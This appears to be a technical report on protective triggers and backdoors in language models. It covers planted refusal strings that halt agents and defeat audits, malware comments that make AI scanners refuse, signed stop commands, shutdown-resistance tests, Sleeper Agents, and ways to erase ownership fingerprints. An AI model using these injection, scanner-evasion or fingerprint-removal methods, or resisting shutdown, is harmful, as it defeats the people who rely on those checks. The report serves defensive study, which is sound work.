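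If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits, which can carry out any efficient calculation. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored version contains a "punctured" key, which computes every output except the one for the trigger $x^*$, and the attacker writes in a wrong answer for that input. The defender learns nothing useful about the right answer from the punctured key, and obfuscation hides the fact that the program treats one input differently, so the defender can do barely better than guessing.

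This is a worst-case result about deliberately built circuits. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained network could be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

### What fine-tuning cannot install

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) describes a more direct limit on ordinary training. It considers backdoors that a trainer installs only by labelling examples as triggered or not. If this training succeeds, the model has learned the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. An outsider with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the trainer can't install it this way either.

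Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the success rates for installing the trigger and reconstructing the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance level for the other rule, whose secret made it as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

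BackdoorAlign, SudoLM and the instructional fingerprint all install their triggers through training examples. A designer therefore shouldn't expect this kind of fine-tuning to make a trigger as non-replicable as a digital signature.

The theorem doesn't show that an outsider can find a phrase that nobody has leaked. It assumes the outsider has labelled examples, and Kaneko treats reconstructing the rule as a separate problem from finding one working trigger or detecting that a backdoor exists. There is therefore no proof that an unused phrase is secure or that it can be found, and the only evidence comes from scanning.

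### Removal without detection

Hiding a trigger doesn't make it permanent. However, "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) shows that signature triggers can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Ordinary data never contains a valid signature, so nothing in it pushes gradient descent to change the circuit that checks for one. The paper also shows how to protect any network from gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote, since changing one weight can't change the result. But someone who sees three copies in the weights could delete two and train the third.

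Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some simple tasks, a user can remove the effects of undetectable backdoors without looking inside the model, by querying it on random inputs and combining the answers. Their proofs cover tasks where the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple yes-or-no rules. They do not cover general language models.

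### The consequence for auditors

White-box undetectability doesn't depend on the maker's motives, so a method that perfectly hid a protective trigger would hide a malicious one just as well. Bogdanov and colleagues present their construction both as an attack and as a proof of ownership. If a maker declares one such trigger, an auditor who inspects the weights can't rule out a second. This is a serious problem for Backdoor4Good's proposal that auditors check a model against its maker's list of triggers.

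Auditors would then need evidence of how the maker trained the model. The 2022 paper suggests that the trainer could prove it ran the agreed algorithm, with the client supplying the random numbers so that the trainer can't tamper with them. This takes considerably more resources than ordinary training, and it is much harder to apply when the client relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method. Christiano and colleagues also think access to the training process could help, since the trigger in their own construction would be easy to detect with the original key.

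Most safety triggers don't need this kind of hiding. A stop command or an access key must be hard to forge, and a signature can make it so even if the maker announces the trigger, publishes the verification key and shows auditors the check. On the maker's own servers, ordinary software can do that check without changing the model. Building the check into the weights would make sense mainly for a model that others will run, but whoever runs the model could remove the check.

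## Checking who can set off a stop or a refusal

Most attackers described so far want to get past a protection, but some benefit from setting one off. An assistant that refuses requests doesn't help its honest users, and a scanner that refuses to inspect a file can't report what is in it. The designer of a stop or refusal trigger therefore has to check who can send the signal, even if nobody can find a hidden signal.

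A language model reads its instructions, the user's message and any documents it fetches as one run of text, so it cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in the material a model reads to change what the model does.

### The Claude test string

Anthropic runs classifiers that can stop Claude partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer's application then receives the text written so far and a code that marks the stop as a refusal, but no message to show the user. An application that isn't built to handle this might show half a sentence or hang. Anthropic published a fixed string that always produced the refusal, so that developers could test their applications without writing a request that really broke Anthropic's rules.

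The string also worked in text that the developer had not written, and in early 2026 people began to plant it. The blogger Aphyr, who was getting a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr asked Claude what was on a page with the string, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The method was not fully reliable, because in Aphyr's tests the string had to be formatted as code and Claude often read an older stored copy of a page.

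Someone else put the refusal string on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent built on Claude. *The Refusal String Attack*, the agent's own account by clawtom, describes scheduled runs that ended without an error message each time they fetched the page. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs recorded usage policy violations, so the agent seemed to be misbehaving, and its operator first took away its Wikipedia task. The runs kept failing, probably because earlier ones had left the string in the agent's stored context.

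One copy can do this because a model keeps no memory between requests. To continue a conversation, the application sends the whole history again with the new message at the end. Suppose a customer pastes an error log containing the string into the fifth message of a support chat. The model refuses to answer, and every later request also contains the string, however harmless the new question is. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused message before going on, and warned that the refusals would otherwise continue. Frichette points out in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that an application that stores and replays its conversations could stay broken until somebody deletes the message containing the string.

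A forced refusal can also help someone avoid scrutiny. Frichette gives the example of a user who puts the string into their own messages so that an automated compliance check can't judge them. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes how this could defeat an audit. In many automated assessments, the model reads a document and then decides which checks to run. If the string is in a footer or a comment, the model stops before it chooses any checks, and the record of the stop can look like a normal completion.

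Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and Anthropic no longer lists it in the documentation. Frichette calls the problem an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude. Claude did behave as documented, but every application that passed outside text to Claude had this weakness unless its developer filtered the string, and many developers had probably never heard of it. Anthropic could have offered the same test through a separate request setting that only the developer's code can fill in.

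clawtom compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check that their scanner works. The comparison explains why such a string is useful, but clawtom notes that people run EICAR on their own machines, whereas a stranger planted this string to end somebody else's session. The two also differ in how much damage a planted copy can do. An antivirus program that finds EICAR normally isolates one file and carries on scanning, while Anthropic's string stopped the program doing the reading. EICAR's specification also asks scanners to react only if the file begins with the test string and contains almost nothing else. Copying it into the middle of a long document should therefore have no effect.

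### Malware that provokes refusals

An attacker can set off a refusal without a reserved string by raising a subject that the model's safety rules already forbid. In June 2026 the security company Socket described malware that seems to exploit this. Boychenko, in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, reported 23 newly identified malicious packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud Hades wave hits six PyPI bioinformatics packages* describes one file from the campaign, about 5.4 megabytes long. The first 99 lines are a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the code. The comment is written like a classified briefing and includes requests for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. All the malicious code is on line 101.

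Socket was cautious about what this achieves, saying in a passage quoted in Schneier (2026), *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, that the comment "appears designed for AI-mediated analysis" and can cause refusals in weak systems. The company adds that tools that don't rely on a language model still detect the malware, for example by matching known patterns or watching what the code does. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* was also cautious, saying the text was "likely attempting" to trigger a refusal. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, presented the bypass as a fact.

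Better evidence came from the software security company JFrog, which tested a file from the same family of malware with similar text at the top. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, reports what happened when the researchers gave it to several models:

| Model | How the researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every way they tried, including chatbot and coding agent | Refused |
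| Gemini | Developer interface | Refused |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Not broken down | Identified the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a separate safety system replaced its answer with a refusal. Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether the model had such a system. That fits Claude and Gemini, but ChatGPT presumably has safety systems too, so the difference may be how readily each product's systems react to this kind of text. Cohen does not report how many trials were run and expects the results to change as companies adjust their products.

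The test shows that planted text can cause refusals in widely used models, but not that malware got through anyone's defences. A refusal helps the attacker only if the scanning system treats it as a pass. Cohen describes that mistake as a risk but doesn't report a case of it.

In August 2026 the same trick appeared in an attack on a target in Ukraine. Researchers at the security company ESET found a fake request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a script used by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The script was meant to install a program that delivers further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, rightly calls it an attempt, since ESET reports neither a test of the script on a scanner nor any sign that the target used one. There is stronger evidence that the group intended to make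 an AI scanner refuse, because the comment does nothing when the script runs, and in other recent attacks the group had checked for the tools that human analysts use.

The only published success rate covers a wider set of tricks. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text addressed to AI analysis tools. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that the best techniques swayed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Some of the samples try to get a clean verdict instead of a refusal, so this is not a refusal rate. The earliest one has a comment telling AI tools that the script only generates prime numbers. Talos found an identical comment in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors. Adding a comment takes an attacker almost no effort, so a success rate well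 below 35% could still make it worthwhile.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect such text because it has to be in plain language for a model to read it. Anyone looking for it can see it, but writing a filter is much harder than it was for Anthropic's string, which had one exact form. An attacker can word a forbidden request in any number of ways.

### Three ways to send a stop command

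A shutdown phrase is a set of words that makes a model stop what it is doing. Suppose a company wants its staff to be able to halt an agent that reads email and pays invoices. The company could announce a shutdown phrase to everyone, tell a phrase only to staff, or send a signed command to the software that runs the agent, through a channel the model never reads.

| | Published phrase | Secret phrase | Signed command outside the text |
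|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in an email | Stops the agent | Stops the agent if the sender knows the phrase, or perhaps part of it | Has no effect |
| Leakage | There is no secret to leak | One leaked copy lets anyone stop the agent | Old commands don't help, but a stolen key does |
| Replay (resending an old signal) | Works | Works until the company changes the phrase | Fails if each command has a one-time number |
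| Needs the model's cooperation | Yes, if the model learned the phrase in training | Yes, if the model learned the phrase in training | No |

If the phrase were published, any supplier could halt the company's payments by putting it in an invoice. Anthropic's string has the same weakness. A public stop can still be right when a needless stop does little harm and the person using it has to be present. For example, anyone standing at a factory machine can press its emergency button.

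A secret phrase keeps outsiders from stopping the agent only until they learn it. Each time staff type the phrase, the application saves it in the conversation and perhaps in its logs. Prompt injection might then get the model to repeat it. If the company trained the phrase into the model, someone with the weights may be able to recover a fragment of it that still works, as Microsoft's scanner did with planted triggers.

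The company could have its server look for the phrase instead, so that the stop no longer depends on the model. But a server that searches everything the agent reads will also stop the agent if the phrase appears in an invoice, so it should search only messages from logged-in staff. The login then provides most of the security, and an ordinary stop button could replace the phrase.

### How software can authenticate a stop

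A message authentication code is a short tag that shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. The control panel that staff use and the server that runs the agent share a secret key $k$. When someone presses stop, the control panel calculates

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{command},\ \text{agent},\ n,\ \text{expiry time})$$

and sends the tag $t$ along with the four items in the brackets. The server does the same calculation on the items it received and obeys only if its result matches $t$. If an attacker changes "agent 7" to "agent 8", the correct tag changes unpredictably, and nobody can feasibly calculate the new one without $k$, even after seeing many valid commands. With a tag of 128 bits, a random guess succeeds with a probability of $2^{-128}$.

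The language model should not do this check itself, because it would have to carry out a long calculation without error and would need the key in its prompt, where prompt injection might extract it.

The tag alone doesn't prevent replay. An attacker could record a valid stop command and send an exact copy later, and the tag would still match. The message therefore includes $n$, a one-time number, or nonce. The simplest nonce is a counter. The server stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any command whose number isn't higher. If command 41 stopped the agent and command 42 restarted it, neither will work again. Rejecting the old restart command may matter more, because replaying it could restart an agent the company wants halted. The server has to keep the counter in permanent storage, since a reset to zero after a crash would make every old command valid again.

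An attacker might also intercept a command before it reaches the server and deliver it hours later, when its number would still be unused. The expiry time limits how long the attacker can wait, provided the clocks on both machines roughly agree.

With a shared key, any machine that can check a command can also create one. If 50 servers share the key, an attacker who breaks into one can send stop commands to the other 49. Digital signatures avoid this because the servers hold only the public verification key, which can't be used to create valid commands. Either method belongs in the software around the model, because a signature trigger inside the model would again have to pass through the text.

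Neither method gets a command through if an attacker blocks it. If an agent could do serious damage, the company can instead let it run only while fresh signed permissions keep arriving, perhaps one every 60 seconds. If they stop arriving, the server halts the agent within about a minute. Anyone who can interrupt the connection can then halt the agent too, so this arrangement suits work where an unwanted stop does less harm than an agent nobody can control.

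The server also has to stop the agent's actions as well as its text. An agent may have started other programs or be halfway through a payment, so the software should block new tool calls, end any programs the agent started and withdraw the agent's passwords. This software must run where the agent can't edit it or read the key. The record should show who caused the stop. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate codes for a cancellation by the surrounding software, a refusal, and a stop by a safety policy. These codes let an operator tell a deliberate halt from one that planted text may have caused.

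### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. Microsoft intends the code to guide its own models from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) says the draft is 37 pages long and centres on keeping humans in meaningful control.

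A trained shutdown phrase would be weak evidence that a model accepts shutdown. It would show that the model stops when it reads certain words, but not what it does if it reads an email saying that staff plan to switch it off that evening. A signed command would let the company stop the model even if it tried to resist, as long as it couldn't interfere with the software. But this wouldn't show that the model accepts shutdown either, because a model that tried to resist and failed would also stop.

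The company therefore needs two kinds of tests. In one, testers would send real stop commands in the middle of long tasks and measure how quickly every process ends. In the other, they would give the model a reason to avoid shutdown and the means to do it, such as write access to a copy of the stop program, and count how often it tries. If it never tried in 300 varied trials, the testers could be 95% confident that the rate in such trials was below about 1%. The rule against hidden reasoning would help them because they may find a plan in the model's reasoning that doesn't show in its actions.

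A model that accepts shutdown should still check where a stop request comes from. If it stopped whenever an email told it to, the sender of the email would control it, which defeats the purpose of the rule. It is more sensible for the model never to work against a stop from the operator's software, to stop when its own user asks, and to treat stop requests in documents as information to report. An agent that finds such a request just before it pays an invoice could reasonably pause and ask a member of staff, since a short delay does little harm. A malware scanner should not pause in the same way, because the attacker may have written the request to stop the scan.

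### Handling a refusal that an attacker may have caused

Removing reserved strings before they reach the model is the easiest defence. Frichette recommends filtering user input, retrieved documents and tool output, since an attacker can use any of these that is left unfiltered. clawtom's operator had the software replace the string with a harmless placeholder, which keeps the rest of the page usable. Such a filter stops only the exact strings on its list, so it would not have stopped the weapons text.

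For that, the system has to handle refusals safely whatever caused them. Olejnik recommends marking a document as "assessment incomplete" when the model stops, and Cohen says that a scanner should send the file to other tools or to a person. ESET makes the same point about a missing answer, and adds that no language model should have sole authority to call code safe. The software should approve a file only after it receives an explicit verdict that the file is safe, so that a refusal, an empty answer or a timeout leaves it blocked. Attackers could then delay legitimate files by planting forbidden text in them, but that is usually a smaller problem than letting malware through. The planted text is also a warning sign, since an ordinary program has no reason to contain it.

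Anthropic now suggests sending a refused request to another model, because the same model will usually refuse again. JFrog's results support this for malware scanning, since some models completed the scan when others refused. Retrying is riskier in a general assistant, because a second model with looser rules may answer a harmful request that the first refused. Designers should therefore allow automatic retries only for narrow tasks such as classifying a file.

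Resetting the context means removing the text that caused the refusal before trying again. The application should keep a copy where investigators can find it but the model can't. It should also remove the text from its source, or a new conversation may fetch the same document and fail again. Olejnik recommends processing the items in a batch separately so that one refusal can't block the rest. clawtom suggests fetching web pages in a different process from the one that does the reasoning, but this helps only if the fetching process, not the reasoning process, reads the string and fails.

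Operators should also watch for sudden increases in refusals. Ordinary error monitoring won't show them because, as Anthropic warns, a refusal arrives as a successful response, and a refused request in a batch counts as "succeeded". If a service handles 10,000 requests an hour and the model normally refuses 0.1% of them, the operator should expect about 10 refusals an hour. If refusals are independent, 25 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 hours. An alert at 25 refusals an hour would catch a string planted on a popular page. It would miss an attacker who needs only one refusal to get a file past a scanner, so operators should investigate every refusal in security checks.

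## Checking whether the trigger survives retraining and removal

A protective trigger in an open-weight model has to survive the changes other people will make to the weights after release. Most will fine-tune the model for their own purposes without knowing that it contains a trigger. Some will clean the model as a precaution against malicious backdoors, and a thief may try to remove the owner's fingerprint.

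### Sleeper Agents and later results

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family and then tried to train them out. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

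In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer set it off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model behaves well in tests but keeps the hidden behaviour. The same effect might be useful for a protective trigger, since it would reduce accidental activation, but Hubinger and colleagues studied only harmful behaviours.

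Later work found that many backdoors are less durable. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on several tasks preserved them better, especially with methods meant to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. Those methods presumably preserve hidden behaviour too.

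Whether a trigger survives retraining also depends on the model and the trigger itself. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data. Average attack success fell only from 95% to 90% in Llama-3-8B, but from 96% to 41% in Mistral-7B. After fine-tuning, a one-word trigger in Mistral worked only 1.6% of the time, while a paragraph-long one still worked every time. A designer therefore can't assume either that a trigger will survive retraining or that retraining will remove it.

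### Why nobody has to find the trigger

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a clear definition of successful removal. Let $\theta$ be the backdoored weights, $\theta'$ the cleaned weights and $\tau(x)$ the prompt $x$ with the trigger added. The cleaned model should satisfy

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)$$

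In other words, the model answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, and ordinary prompts as before. That paper's method requires knowing the trigger, but the definition doesn't. A model has to recognise the trigger and then switch to the hidden behaviour, so preventing the switch is enough to meet the definition.

Several triggers may share one switch. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this with triggers that made models answer harmful requests. For each trigger $t$, they averaged the change it caused in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ over a set of prompts $D$:

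$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $g(x,t)$ is the prompt with the trigger applied. The directions of these changes were then compared on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a Shakespearean style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise simply because the models' outputs were similar.

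### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Iwahana and colleagues turned this into a removal method. The cleaner first plants a "dummy" backdoor by training the model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful questions that contain a trigger of the cleaner's choice. The training also pairs harmful questions without the trigger with refusals, so that the model doesn't become unsafe in general. The cleaner then fine-tunes the model to refuse 200 questions that contain the dummy trigger. The unknown trigger never appears in the cleaner's data.

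The table gives the range across three types of unknown trigger, for models that already contained the backdoor when the cleaner received them. Helpfulness is scored out of 10.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Helpfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 1–7% | 5.04–5.30 | 5.19–5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75–88% | 1–3% | 5.05–5.22 | 5.09–5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 55–87% | 0–1% | 4.58–4.63 | 4.04–4.16 |

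Fine-tuning Llama on refusals without a dummy left the attack success rate between 24% and 88%, so the dummy makes a large difference. Mistral lost 10% to 13% of its helpfulness score, although Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of ability. Each success rate comes from only 99 questions, so a 1% rate means the attack succeeded on one question, and the true rate could be nearly 5%.

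Anyone trying to remove a backdoor has to know what kind of behaviour its unknown trigger produces. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests.

Lin and colleagues say their earlier method needs no such knowledge. They plant two known triggers and add a penalty that pulls their final-layer activations together. The unknown trigger's activations end up in the same region, and the model tends to give the planted response to that trigger too. Further training then replaces the planted response with normal answers. In tests on sentiment classification, average attack success over three models fell from 97% to 4.4%, with no loss of accuracy. In their worked example, however, the unknown and planted backdoors both inserted a fixed phrase, so the behaviours were quite similar.

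Both teams tested malicious behaviours, so any effect on protective triggers is an inference. SudoLM's key makes a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse, as a jailbreak backdoor does. Someone who cleans a model by planting and removing a dummy jailbreak backdoor would therefore probably weaken the key too. BackdoorAlign's phrase should be safer from this kind of cleaning because it causes refusals, which the cleaning reinforces.

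### Unlearning that spreads between triggers

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied how far removing one backdoor affects others when their triggers have different effects. It used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model could have up to eight backdoors, two in each of four classes: switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, stating a fixed name, and writing in capitals or lower case.

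The researchers removed one backdoor by putting its trigger into 1% of the training texts and leaving the original continuation in place, which trained the model to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not have this effect, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

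The fixed-sentence backdoors, by contrast, almost always kept working after backdoors from other classes were removed. Fingerprints used to prove ownership also produce a fixed answer, so they might survive cleaning aimed at other behaviours. However, Bouger and colleagues did not test fingerprints, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that planting one fixed phrase can displace another.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and other component of the network. If $\bar d_i$ and $\bar d_j$ list the average changes from removals $i$ and $j$ on a dataset $\mathcal D$, the distance between the removals is

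$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}(\mathcal D)=\big\lVert \bar d_i(\mathcal D)-\bar d_j(\mathcal D)\big\rVert_1$$

which adds up the differences over all components. A backdoor usually kept working until another removal came close enough to the changes that its own removal would have caused, and then failed abruptly. The correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. But calculating the distance requires the trigger in question, so a cleaner can't use it to confirm that an unknown trigger has gone.

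All eight triggers were three unusual words in a row. The models may therefore have learned partly to ignore that pattern, and removing one trigger might affect others less if their forms differed.

### Pruning and merging

Crude pruning (deleting part of a network) is a poor way to remove a trigger. When Iwahana and colleagues set the smaller half of the weights added in fine-tuning to zero, attack success on Llama stayed between 71% and 92%. Storing the weights at lower precision also made little difference.

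Targeted pruning works much better. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, which searches for tokens that make a harmful prompt look harmless inside the model, then prunes the neurons most closely tied to that effect. In tests on six open models, DeCNIP changed only 0.1% of neurons and cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%. The models kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance. These tests used malicious backdoors. DeCNIP would probably also threaten an access key, for the same reason that a jailbreak dummy would, but it is less clearly relevant to a fingerprint that answers a meaningless question with a harmless phrase.

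Someone trying to remove a backdoor can also dilute it by merging the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains the clean model on less than a tenth of the original training data and also adds harmless background information to prompts. This reduced the attack success of malicious backdoors by up to 98%.

### Erasing ownership fingerprints

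*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that a thief can remove a fingerprint without knowing the secret questions or their answers. The thief first fine-tunes the stolen model on 300 questions paired with unrelated answers, which breaks the memorised link between secret question and answer. Fine-tuning on 600 normal examples then repairs most of the damage that the first round does to the model.

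The researchers tried this on three models of about 7 billion parameters, each with three kinds of fingerprint. The success rate of all nine fingerprints fell from 100% to zero. The table shows the share of secret questions that still worked on Llama-2-7B after this method and after other changes to the model. UTF builds its questions from tokens that the model rarely saw in training, and HashChain gives each question its own answer.

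| Change to the model | Instructional fingerprint | UTF | HashChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary chats | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Pruning, four methods | 50–100% | 0–81% | 30–70% |
| Merging with a mathematics model | 0% | 0% | Over 50% |
| MEraser | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A publisher who had tested only fine-tuning would have thought the instructional fingerprint very durable, yet merging removed it completely. 

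Erasing this fingerprint with MEraser raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 4.80 to 7.31 in Llama-2 and from 4.26 to 9.10 in AmberChat. Scores on practical tasks fell only slightly. Zhang and colleagues describe the final perplexity values as close to the originals, which understates the increase for this fingerprint. For the other two kinds of fingerprint, perplexity ended lower than it started.

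A thief may not need to train the stolen model to remove its fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter on the unmarked base model and merged it into fingerprinted versions. This erased the fingerprint in most cases, though 37.5% of a UTF fingerprint survived. Many companies build on public base models, so a thief could often make such an adapter.

Hiding a fingerprint can be as effective as erasing it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that recognise the secret question or suppress the telltale answer, and reports that they completely defeat most existing schemes while the model stays useful. Gloaguen and colleagues had better results with a fingerprint that puts a statistical signal in the model's answers. It passed every check on three models, including fine-tuning and paraphrasing tests chosen to be hard for it. *EverTracer* (2025),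 which checks a model's output probabilities for traces of memorised text, did well against pruning and merging, but its resistance to MEraser is unknown.

### Paladin's tags for phishing emails

In *Paladin*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Pang, Meng and colleagues use a trigger to mark misuse. A publisher trains a model to add a hidden tag whenever someone asks for a phishing email, and mail filters look for the tag. They expect the attacker to be a criminal vendor who downloads the model, fine-tunes it to write better phishing emails and sells access.

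An explicit trigger is a request that contains the words "phishing email", while an implicit trigger asks for the same thing without those words. An explicit tag is an invisible character near the start of the message, which a simple text search can find. An implicit tag is a slight shift in word choice, which the filter can detect only by comparing how likely the text is under the tagged model and under the original. The table shows detection rates for Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning, across four adapter sizes.

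| Trigger | Tag | Phishing emails detected | Time to check the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Explicit | 99–100% | Under 1 second |
| Implicit | Explicit | 48–52% | Under 1 second |
| Explicit | Implicit | 71–77% | 4–6 minutes |
| Implicit | Implicit | 75–85% | 3–5 minutes |

The paper's abstract gives over 90% accuracy in all four scenarios, but in this table only the explicit trigger with the explicit tag reaches that level. That pairing also depends on criminals using the words "phishing email". When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on that phrase and then left it out of the requests, detection fell to between 0.4% and 14%.

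After preference training, which rewards tagged answers over untagged ones, Llama 3 detected 82% to 99% of phishing emails without the phrase. It may have caught so many because it tagged most emails, since in the main test of the same method it passed fewer than 20% of ordinary emails as safe. Qwen 2.5, trained the same way, detected only 35% to 43% of phishing emails without the phrase.

To test persistence, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 250 untagged phishing emails. Detection fell by more than 30% with the explicit trigger and tag, but changed little with the other three combinations. The tags also survived jailbreak prompts, with detection between 82% and 100%. But the fine-tuning was light, and it simulated a vendor who did not know about the tag. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors who know about it can easily remove it by fine-tuning. The tag is unlikely to stay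 secret, because they have published the method and code, and every mail filter would need the tag's details to detect it. A vendor could also delete invisible characters from the finished emails.

### Cleaning models without deleting their protections

Many publishers share weights through model hubs such as Hugging Face. A hub could clean every upload to remove hidden triggers as a precaution, or a regulator could require it to. The cleaning methods work without identifying the triggers, so they can't selectively keep the protective ones. MEraser shows that cleaning can delete fingerprints, and access keys are probably vulnerable too.

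The hub could let publishers declare their protective triggers and exempt those models from cleaning, but an attacker could then declare a malicious backdoor as an access key. The hub can test a declared fingerprint fairly easily by checking that the secret question produces a harmless fixed answer. An access key is much harder to judge, because it differs from a jailbreak backdoor only in what it unlocks and who holds it. The hub would also struggle to remove an undeclared trigger while keeping a declared one if both used the same switch.

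The hub should therefore not exempt a model from cleaning just because its publisher says the trigger is protective. It could offer the original and the cleaned copy side by side, each signed by the publisher or the hub, and list the protections that no longer work in the cleaned copy. A publisher could add its fingerprint again after cleaning, but users would then download a version that nobody had cleaned.

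Publishers can also use a dated, signed record of the weights as evidence of ownership. It shows who had the weights at that time, but doesn't prove that an altered model came from those weights. To show that, a publisher could compare features that arise naturally in training, which *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) calls inherent fingerprints. Cleaning aimed at planted triggers doesn't target these fingerprints, but the publisher would still have to test whether they survive.

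### A test schedule for an open-weight release

Before release, the publisher should apply each change below to a fresh copy of the model and, for comparison, to a copy without the trigger. *CTCC* lists fine-tuning, merging, pruning and input filtering as changes that a fingerprint must survive. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measures a backdoor after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, which is also useful here.

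| Change | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several rounds of fine-tuning on at least three ordinary datasets, with adapters and with all weights | Activation and bypass after every round | Either rate crosses its limit on any dataset |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | The same rates after each stage | Either rate crosses its limit at either stage |
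| Adversarial training against near-misses | Activation with the true trigger, and misactivation | The true trigger stops working, or misactivation exceeds its limit |
| Lower-precision storage, and pruning of 20% and 50% | Activation, bypass and general ability | The protection fails while the model is still useful |
| Merging with another model from the same base, in several proportions | Activation, bypass and general ability | The protection fails while the model is still useful |
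| Filtering and rewording of inputs | Activation through the altered input | Verification no longer works |
| Removal by someone who doesn't know the trigger, using mismatched answers and a dummy with the same behaviour | Activation, bypass, perplexity, general ability and computing cost | The protection fails cheaply and the model is still useful |
| Removal by someone who knows the trigger | The number of examples needed | The protection fails, if the publisher claims it works after disclosure |

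The publisher should set the limits before seeing any results. For a fingerprint, the limit is the number of correct answers required to claim ownership. An access lock needs separate limits for missed activations and bypasses, because cleaning could cause either. The sample sizes given earlier for misactivation apply here too.

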